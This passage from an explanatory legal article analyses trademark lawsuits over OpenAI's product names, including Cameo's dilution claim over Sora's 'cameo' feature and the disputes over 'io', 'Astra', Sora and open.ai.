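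OpenAI's state of mind matters for profits, legal fees and, above all, punitive damages. Cameo's best evidence is that OpenAI opened the app to everyone under the same name a week after refusing to change it. OpenAI can answer that the trademark office had once refused to register "cameo", so OpenAI had an honest reason to think the word was free to use. An honest mistake about the law can still be infringement, but it isn't malice, so punitive damages look unlikely on the public evidence.

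### Is Cameo famous enough for a dilution claim?

The two dilution claims, which Judge Lee did not decide in November, may be broader than the infringement claims because they do not require confusion or similar products. If Cameo won on dilution, it might be able to stop OpenAI from using the name for a writing tool or a web browser.

The Trademark Dilution Revision Act of 2006 protects only famous marks from dilution. A mark is famous if "the general consuming public of the United States" widely recognizes it as a sign of its owner's products. Judges may consider how long and how widely the owner has advertised, how much it sells and where, how many people recognize the mark, and whether it is registered. Recognition within one trade or among one group of fans is not enough. California's statute uses a similar test, based on recognition by the public in that state.

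The owner must also have become famous before the defendant started using the name, which for Cameo means before 30 September 2025. Publicity from the lawsuit does not count.

Dilution can take two forms, and Cameo alleged both. The first, blurring, weakens the link between a name and its owner. If an airline, a bank and a brewery all called themselves Cameo, people wouldn't think one company ran them all, but the word would bring the video marketplace to mind less readily. Cameo alleged that OpenAI's feature was "whittling away" the distinctiveness of its name this way, and that OpenAI's size made the danger worse.

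Tarnishment harms a famous name's reputation by linking it with something unpleasant or shoddy. A typical example is *V Secret Catalogue v. Moseley* (2010), in which a federal appeals court ruled for Victoria's Secret against a shop called Victor's Little Secret that sold sex toys. Cameo said the public would connect its name with "AI slop", deepfakes and OpenAI's "questionable business practices".

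Blurring is the stronger of the two theories, because OpenAI used the identical word and Sora's users and the press adopted it within days. Tarnishment depends on a judge or jury accepting that AI-generated clips are disreputable in something like the way sex toys were in the Victoria's Secret case. Many people look down on such clips, but millions enjoy them. Cameo will also find it harder to argue that silly videos are foreign to its brand, because its own complaint describes its range as running from the profound "to the ridiculous". Its better argument is that customers pay for a greeting they trust a real person made, and a convincing fake under the same name undermines that trust.

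In January 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Lee to dismiss Cameo's trademark claim, arguing that Cameo had not shown its name was well enough known, according to Weld's *OpenAI Says Cameo Lacks Name Recognition For TM Claim* (2026).

### The evidence of fame

Cameo's complaint says that its brand is "unquestionably famous the world over". Besides the press coverage and social media following that Judge Lee noted in November, Cameo cites more than ten million videos and other "magical moments" worldwide. *Fast Company* ranked it first among the most innovative social media companies of 2020, LinkedIn listed it among the best startups to work for, and *Forbes* named it one of America's best startup employers. Cameo has been mentioned in several episodes of *The Simpsons* and *Saturday Night Live*, and on *The Tonight Show* and *The Daily Show*.

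The awards for employers are of almost no use here, since they reflect the views of job-seekers and business journalists. Ten million is a respectable figure for a young company, but it covers eight years and every country, and some customers buy repeatedly. The complaint gives no figure for American sales or advertising and mentions no survey of how many Americans know the name. The television jokes are Cameo's best evidence, because comedy writers with a national audience do not normally build jokes on a company that viewers have never heard of.

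Courts have rejected claims of fame from companies with better evidence. In *Thane International v. Trek Bicycle* (2002), the Ninth Circuit said that a famous mark must be something like a household name. Trek sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of bicycles a year, and the cyclist Lance Armstrong had appeared with one on Wheaties cereal boxes. The court still found too little proof of fame among the general public and noted that many products appear in the press without entering the national consciousness. In *Coach Services v. Triumph Learning* (2012), another federal appeals court held that Coach, the handbag maker, had failed to prove fame for dilution, partly because it had not properly submitted some of its sales evidence. The court did accept that Coach was famous under the looser standard for confusion.

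Cameo can distinguish *Trek* because a bicycle in a photograph is only part of the background, while a joke about Cameo refers to the company directly. But Cameo has the same difficulty as both companies, because its name is an ordinary word. The *Trek* court thought a famous mark should bring its owner to mind in almost any context, and many people who hear "cameo" without context will think of a brief film appearance or a brooch. Apple and Target have overcome the same problem, but they had decades of advertising and shops in most American cities.

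Cameo's theory of reverse confusion is also awkward for its dilution claim. To support the theory, Cameo said that it had "only a fraction" of OpenAI's reach and pointed to people who were just discovering its service, whereas a household name would have few people left to discover it. The rules allow a plaintiff to plead conflicting theories, so this does not defeat the dilution claim, but OpenAI's lawyers would surely read both passages to a jury.

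### How a judge would decide the motion

A motion to dismiss tests the complaint before either side has to prove anything. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and asks whether they make the claim plausible, but disregards bare conclusions. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, set out this standard three weeks before the report of OpenAI's motion, in a separate case that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI. Cameo's statement that its trademark "is famous in the United States" is such a conclusion, while its claims about television appearances and ten million videos are factual allegations.

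The Ziff Davis case is mainly about copyright, but it included a dilution claim over seven brands: Mashable, Lifehacker, CNET, ZDNET, PCMag, BabyCenter and IGN. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed part of that claim and let the rest continue. He dismissed it for the brands whose fame Ziff Davis had not sufficiently alleged, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Ziff Davis's publications together receive hundreds of millions of visits a month, but a company's large total audience does not make each of its brands famous. The decision does not bind Judge Lee, but it shows judges are willing to reject fame claims at this early stage and gave OpenAI a recent example to cite.

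In November, Judge Lee accepted much of Cameo's evidence of recognition, but only under the lower standard that applies to infringement. She could reasonably let the dilution claim go forward and leave fame for trial, or dismiss the claim and let Cameo add a survey and American sales figures. If the claim reaches a jury, fame will probably be the weakest part of Cameo's case.

Losing the dilution claim would cost Cameo little money. The federal statute allows a court to award profits or damages for dilution only if the conduct was wilful, a requirement that does not apply to infringement. For blurring, Cameo would have to prove that OpenAI wilfully intended to trade on the recognition of Cameo's name, and for tarnishment, that it wilfully intended to harm the name's reputation. Cameo would have almost no chance of proving tarnishment was wilful, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to want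 "cameo" to sound bad while using the word to sell its own app. Cameo's four other claims would continue either way.

### Where the case stands

The last reported event in the lawsuit is OpenAI's motion of 16 April 2026 to drop its appeal. Between then and early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling on the dilution claim, an amended complaint, a settlement or a trial date. On 19 June, Law360's list of its stories on the case included the January motion but no decision on it. The list also omits the withdrawn appeal, so Judge Lee may have made a ruling that isn't listed.

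Both companies now have good reasons to settle. OpenAI no longer has a Sora app to use the name in, and a trial over eight weeks of use could cost it more in legal fees than it would owe Cameo. Cameo already has the ban it most wanted, and a trial would put its trademark at risk, because OpenAI could try to persuade a jury that the word just describes celebrity videos or has become the ordinary name for them. In a settlement, OpenAI might promise never to use the name for video, with or without a payment. Companies usually keep such terms private, so the only public sign may be a short notice asking the judge to dismiss the case.

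## How does the case compare with other disputes over OpenAI's names?

At least four companies sued OpenAI over a name between June 2025 and October 2026, and Cameo was the second. The first, a small maker of wearable devices called iyO, won a restraining order and then an injunction from another judge in Judge Lee's court. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the restraining order, and that review is the best available guide to how OpenAI's appeal against Cameo might have ended. In an older case, OpenAI sued to defend its own name against a man who had bought the web address open.ai.

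### iyO's suit over the name "io"

In May 2025 OpenAI bought io Products, a hardware start-up founded by Apple's former chief designer, Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion, and announced the venture in a video on 21 May. Another company, iyO, already had a federal registration for "IYO", which it used for devices that let people work with phones, AI and the internet without a screen. iyO sued on 9 June, calling the new name a "homophone" of its own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman, OpenAI Face Trademark Lawsuit Over ‘Homophone’ Name* (2025). It said that Altman and OpenAI had known its brand since at least 2022, when the two sides discussed working together. It also said that OpenAI had refused to give up the name when asked, and that the confusion had scared off iyO's investors, as Fortune (2025) reported.

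OpenAI told the court that it had nothing on sale, that any confusion was "purely hypothetical", and that the claim had come too early, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fires Back at IYO’s Bid to Block Use of Io Products* (2025).

On 20 June, Judge Trina Thompson barred OpenAI from using "io" to market or sell products related to iyO's. OpenAI took the name off its website and promotional material. iyO still asked her to hold OpenAI in contempt over a website post, but in September she found that OpenAI had not broken the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Sanctions for Website Post in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025).

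OpenAI had meanwhile appealed, and on 3 December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the restraining order. The judges rejected the argument that iyO had sued too early. A company can infringe by advertising as well as by selling, and OpenAI's side had made its video to build anticipation for a first product, so the video itself was arguably an infringing advertisement. Even if it wasn't, io Products had a working prototype and planned to release something in 2026, which made infringement imminent enough for a court to consider.

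The appeal did help OpenAI somewhat, because the judges read the order as covering only products sufficiently similar to iyO's "audio computer" and said that OpenAI could still use "io" for unrelated ones.

### Why dropping the name did not prevent the injunction

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI told Judge Thompson that it had decided not to use "io" after all. It suggested that she leave the restraining order in place and postpone the April hearing on a longer-lasting injunction until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026). She refused in March because OpenAI had waited more than six months after the acquisition to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026). She granted the injunction on 23 April.

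OpenAI argued that the dispute had become moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to decide. Judge Thompson answered with the voluntary cessation rule, under which stopping the disputed conduct does not usually end a case. The defendant must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. She held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that OpenAI had not met this deliberately hard test.

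OpenAI's main evidence was a sworn declaration from Peter Welinder, a vice president at the company. He said that after the acquisition OpenAI had reviewed how future devices would fit its brand, and had decided not to use "io" or "IYO" to name, advertise or sell any AI hardware. OpenAI could reverse that decision, which also covers only those two names. iyO's lawyer Anthony Viola argued that OpenAI had not given up its ability to use "a different variation of IYO", according to Mintz's *Judge Questions OpenAI's Position in Ongoing Trademark Dispute*.

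iyO had also found eight trademark applications for similar names, covering computer hardware, by a company called Weynorth Limited. It asked OpenAI for any documents about Weynorth. OpenAI objected to the requests and did not say whether it had any connection with the company, and Judge Thompson counted that silence against it. On the day of the hearing OpenAI said that Weynorth had abandoned the applications four days earlier, but the judge declined to consider this because it came after the deadline for new material. Nothing in her order establishes that Weynorth was acting for OpenAI. The burden of proof decided the point: OpenAI had to remove the doubt and had left it standing.

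Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reported that at the April hearing she also called it a "red flag" that OpenAI's commitment seemed to run only until January 2027, about a month before the company said it might launch its hardware. The date may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had said all along that a court should wait for a real product, and by January 2027 it would nearly have had one.

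Judge Thompson added an argument from an older Ninth Circuit case, *Polo Fashions v. Dick Bruhn* (1986), that if defendants sincerely intend not to infringe, an injunction "harms them little". The argument is sensible but slightly too easy, because it would justify an injunction despite almost any promise not to infringe, however honest. An injunction also costs money, even for a company that means to obey it. iyO had already brought one contempt motion, and OpenAI complained about what it had spent defending itself. OpenAI had won that motion, but the judge did not count the expense as a hardship, on the ground that a party cannot complain about litigation its own infringement caused.

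The ruling is relevant to Cameo because OpenAI gave up "cameo" only under a court order. If OpenAI ever asks Judge Lee to lift her injunction because Sora has closed, Cameo can point out that another judge in the same court found a vice president's sworn statement insufficient. Judge Lee does not have to follow that ruling, and a binding promise from OpenAI that had no end date and also covered similar names would be much harder to dismiss.

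On 27 July 2026 the parties in the "io" dispute told the court that they had settled in principle, according to 9to5Mac's *iyO’s trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026). The court had not yet heard OpenAI's request to alter or dissolve the injunction over "io". By then iyO had added claims that Tang Tan, a co-founder of io Products, had obtained its trade secrets through a former iyO executive, so those claims may have contributed to the settlement as much as the dispute over the name did.

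### The same factors in two cases

The Ninth Circuit assessed iyO's claim with the same Sleekcraft factors that Judge Lee had used twelve days earlier. But iyO alleged reverse confusion, in which people think the smaller company's product comes from the larger newcomer, while Judge Lee relied on forward confusion.

| Factor | "io": Ninth Circuit, December 2025 | "Cameo": Judge Lee, November 2025 |
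|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | Favoured iyO, because "IYO" was distinctive and press coverage had made "io" commercially strong | Favoured Cameo, because its own name was at least suggestive and well known |
| Similarity of the marks | Favoured iyO: one letter apart and identical in sound | Favoured Cameo: the same word |
| Relatedness of the products | Favoured iyO: both companies promised a more natural way to use AI than a traditional computer | Heavily favoured Cameo: some of the videos were almost impossible to tell apart |
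| Type of product and buyer care | Neutral: a fairly expensive device, but marketed to the general public | Favoured Cameo: short entertainment videos for the general public |
| Marketing channels | Little or no weight, because nearly everyone markets online | Neutral, for lack of evidence |
| Actual confusion | Slightly favoured iyO, because its investors' reactions could partly stand in for those of consumers | Marginally favoured Cameo, on a few examples |

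The Ninth Circuit treated the similarity of the names and the relatedness of the products as the factors that always matter, and Cameo's evidence on both was at least as good as iyO's. OpenAI used Cameo's exact word, while "io" and "IYO" look different on a page. Both video services were open to the public, so Judge Lee could compare real products. The Ninth Circuit had to compare iyO's device with one that OpenAI had not described, and it relied partly on a message in which io Products called its product "competitive" with iyO's.

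iyO had the better evidence of harm. Its chief executive and investors gave sworn statements that the "io" launch had endangered its fundraising. Judge Lee's alternative finding that Cameo's reputation would suffer rested largely on the complaint.

iyO later produced something else that the November order in Cameo's case lacked, a consumer survey. Its expert, Mark Keegan, reported that 62.3 per cent of respondents were confused, or 24 per cent after he subtracted the result from a control group. That is well above the 15 per cent that trademark owners usually hope for. The figures also imply that about 38 per cent of the control group gave confused answers without being shown the disputed name, so much of the raw result came from guessing or from something else in the design.

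OpenAI objected that Keegan's survey left out the company's name and swirl logo, which real buyers would have seen. It also objected that more than 35 per cent of his test respondents had household incomes below $50,000, although iyO's device cost $999 and required a custom fitting. Judge Thompson said that such criticisms affect a survey's weight, not whether a court may consider it, and she left the accuracy of the method for later. She did change her view of buyer care, finding that factor neutral after OpenAI produced descriptions of a product aimed at audiophiles and early adopters. Cameo should expect the same objections to any survey it commissions, especially about whether the researchers showed people Sora's watermark.

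### How OpenAI's Cameo appeal might have fared

No appeals judge considered the Cameo injunction but, judging from the "io" ruling, OpenAI would probably have lost on confusion. The Ninth Circuit reviews a finding of likely confusion only for clear error, so it overturns the finding only if it is firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake. Reasonable doubts about how many Sora users wanted celebrity greetings, or how many viewers noticed the watermark, would not have been enough. If iyO's case survived that review with no competing product on the market, Cameo's very likely would have too.

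OpenAI could more easily have challenged Judge Lee's February finding on marketing. The "io" panel gave shared online marketing little or no weight, and OpenAI could have argued that recruiting celebrities on social media is hardly more distinctive. But winning that argument would have removed only one supporting factor, and the identical name and similar videos would still have counted against OpenAI.

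The "io" ruling offers much less guidance on OpenAI's best argument, that it used "cameo" in its dictionary sense, because nobody in the "io" case was using a name to describe anything. Judge Thompson had classed "IYO" as arbitrary or fanciful, and OpenAI did not dispute that the name was distinctive. A different panel could therefore have upheld all of Judge Lee's findings on confusion and still decided that she had defined descriptive use too strictly. Appeals judges decide legal questions of that kind without deferring to the trial judge.

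Even then, OpenAI would have had to meet fair use's other conditions, which are good faith and use of the word other than as a brand. Judge Lee's remark that "cameo" was Sora's "app-defining feature" suggested that OpenAI would struggle to meet the second. A panel that disagreed with her about the dictionary might well have returned the case to her to decide these conditions. A complete reversal looks much less likely than not. OpenAI could more realistically have hoped for a narrower reading of the ban, like the one it obtained over "io", but Judge Lee had already limited her November order to video products.

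Timing may have mattered as much as the legal merits. The Ninth Circuit took a little over five months to decide the "io" appeal. At that pace, it would have ruled on "cameo" in about August 2026, nearly four months after the Sora app closed.

The "io" decision also shows that OpenAI could have appealed Judge Lee's temporary restraining order in November without waiting for the injunction. Parties normally cannot appeal such orders. The judges allowed the appeal in the "io" case because both sides had argued at a hearing and the order lasted well past the usual 14 days, and both were also true in Cameo's case.

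### TradeSun and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026. On 5 October, a California software company, TradeSun, sued over the name in the same federal court, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因GPT-6 Astra名称遭起诉，软件公司称早在2021年已使用该商标* (2026). TradeSun says it has sold AI software as ASTRA since 2021 and obtained a federal registration in 2022. Its product extracts and checks data from business documents, screens for risks and automates the steps that follow.

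TradeSun pleads reverse confusion. It fears that customers who now come across its product will assume that OpenAI owns it, supplies the model behind it or sponsors it, or that TradeSun is an imitator. TradeSun also says that the two companies are competing for the same customers, since OpenAI offers Astra to banks and other businesses for much the same work, as 杨 reported in *OpenAI遭商标侵权诉讼，"Astra"名称引发法律纠纷*. OpenAI has since extended the name to specialized products such as Astra for Law. TradeSun wants the court to find infringement, order OpenAI to remove "Astra" from all its products, and award TradeSun the profits OpenAI made from the name.

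An OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint had no basis. As of 7 October, the court had not ruled on anything, and news outlets do not appear to have reported any later developments.

OpenAI cannot easily reuse its defence from Cameo's case, because "astra", Latin for "stars", does not describe a language model. That makes TradeSun's name legally stronger than Cameo's. OpenAI can still argue that banks are harder to confuse than people sharing a birthday video, because they choose software slowly, through procurement departments that know who the supplier is. It can also argue that other technology companies use the word, since a name that many businesses share usually gets narrower protection. Google, for example, announced an AI assistant called Project Astra in 2024.

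OpenAI also has much more at stake in the dispute over "Astra". "Cameo" was a label inside one app, and OpenAI replaced it within months. An order against "Astra" would affect the name of the company's main product, and a judge considering a ban before trial would have to decide how much weight to give a loss that large. TradeSun could cite Judge Lee's reason for giving little weight to OpenAI's Sora launch.

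### OverDrive's Sora

OverDrive, which supplies digital books to libraries, sued OpenAI over the name of the Sora app on 19 November 2025, two days before Judge Lee's emergency order. OverDrive has run a reading app for schools, also called Sora, since 2018. It filed the suit in federal court in Ohio and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to School Library Journal.

OverDrive alleges that OpenAI intentionally adopted the same name and a confusingly similar icon and colours, according to Publishers Weekly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Infringes Sora Library App Trademark, OverDrive Says* (2025) adds that OpenAI had told OverDrive that Sora was only a ChatGPT feature, before releasing it as a separate app. If OverDrive can prove that exchange, it would show that OpenAI knew of the objection, but not that the reassurance was false when OpenAI gave it, since companies do turn features into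 apps.

OpenAI would likely argue that a school library app and a video generator do different jobs for different people, so the shared name misleads nobody. OverDrive would reply that students use both kinds of app on the same phones. Sora's closure has removed most of the reason for a ban before trial, and the press does not appear to have reported a ruling on OverDrive's request.

### When OpenAI was the trademark owner

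Guy Ravine bought the address open.ai in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI announced its founding. He hoped to build tools that would let people interested in AI work together. Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, he applied to register "Open AI", with a space. The trademark office refused because the words merely described a feature of his service, so he settled for the Supplemental Register, a secondary list for names that are not yet distinctive enough for full registration.

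OpenAI could not register "OpenAI" either, because the trademark office found the name descriptive and Ravine opposed the application. OpenAI tried to buy the open.ai domain and failed, according to TMCA's *Will the Real OpenAI Please Stand Up*, and sued Ravine in August 2023. By then Ravine had launched an image generator and a chatbot on the site.

Ravine answered that he had used the name first and that OpenAI was the newcomer swamping him. *ChatGPT, How Do I Win a Trademark Lawsuit* (2025) recounts that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let his reverse confusion claim go ahead in February 2025 but warned that finding evidence for it was "a separate issue". One of OpenAI's defences in reply was that he had waited far too long to object to a name it had used since 2015.

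She ruled for OpenAI without a trial, after a hearing in July 2025. The *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California cancelled Ravine's registration because he had misled the trademark office. He had submitted a picture of a discussion site called Hub as proof that he was using the name in 2015, but he didn't release Hub until 2016, and the comments visible in the picture came from his own employee.

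Both sides agreed that customers were confusing Ravine with OpenAI, which left the question of who owned the name. Because OpenAI did not dispute that its name was descriptive, it had to prove that people had come to recognize "OpenAI" as a brand before November 2022, when Ravine moved from discussion tools into image generation. The judge found the proof overwhelming. Three million people were using OpenAI's image generator that month, and *Time* had named the company among the 100 most influential of the year. One of Ravine's later tools had at most 37 American users. The judge permanently banned Ravine from using "Open AI" for AI products or as a web address.

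Ravine had relied on an internal OpenAI survey that seemed to show low awareness of the brand in 2023. The judge agreed with OpenAI that the survey had sampled the wrong people, because the test is whether users of a company's products connect the name with it. OpenAI's expert put recognition among users at 60 per cent.

Cameo could use that ruling if a jury decides that "cameo" describes celebrity videos and Cameo has to prove recognition. It could then quote OpenAI's successful argument and survey people who buy such videos.

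The same decision also helps OpenAI. Ravine's expert, a linguist, had pointed out that "open" has many meanings, and the judge replied that one descriptive meaning is enough. By that reasoning, it doesn't help Cameo that a cameo is also a brooch. OpenAI has also been consistent. It has treated both "OpenAI" and "cameo" as descriptive, and it won protection for its own name by proving recognition.

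### What the disputes reveal about OpenAI

Other businesses often challenge OpenAI's names, and by April 2026 two of them had obtained provisional injunctions. iyO settled before trial, and none of the four suits against OpenAI is known to have ended in a final judgment of infringement.

The number of lawsuits over a company's names is a poor measure of how carefully it picks them, because it leaves out the names that drew no complaint. Judge Gonzalez Rogers noted that OpenAI had released more than 20 products and services since 2016. OpenAI's size also makes disputes more likely. When it launches something, almost every earlier user of the name hears about it within days, and the theory of reverse confusion works best against a large, well-known newcomer.

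Companies normally have lawyers search for earlier users of a name before a launch, and they keep the advice confidential. TradeSun argues that OpenAI, an experienced trademark owner, could easily have found TradeSun's registration. OpenAI may never have looked, or it may have found the registration and judged that a document-processing tool and a language model could share a word, as unrelated businesses often do.

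The evidence closest to bad faith comes from the "io" case, where Judge Thompson counted intent in iyO's favour. iyO said OpenAI's side had learned of its brand through several meetings and a demonstration of its products. But OpenAI had little to gain from customers who mistook its device for iyO's.
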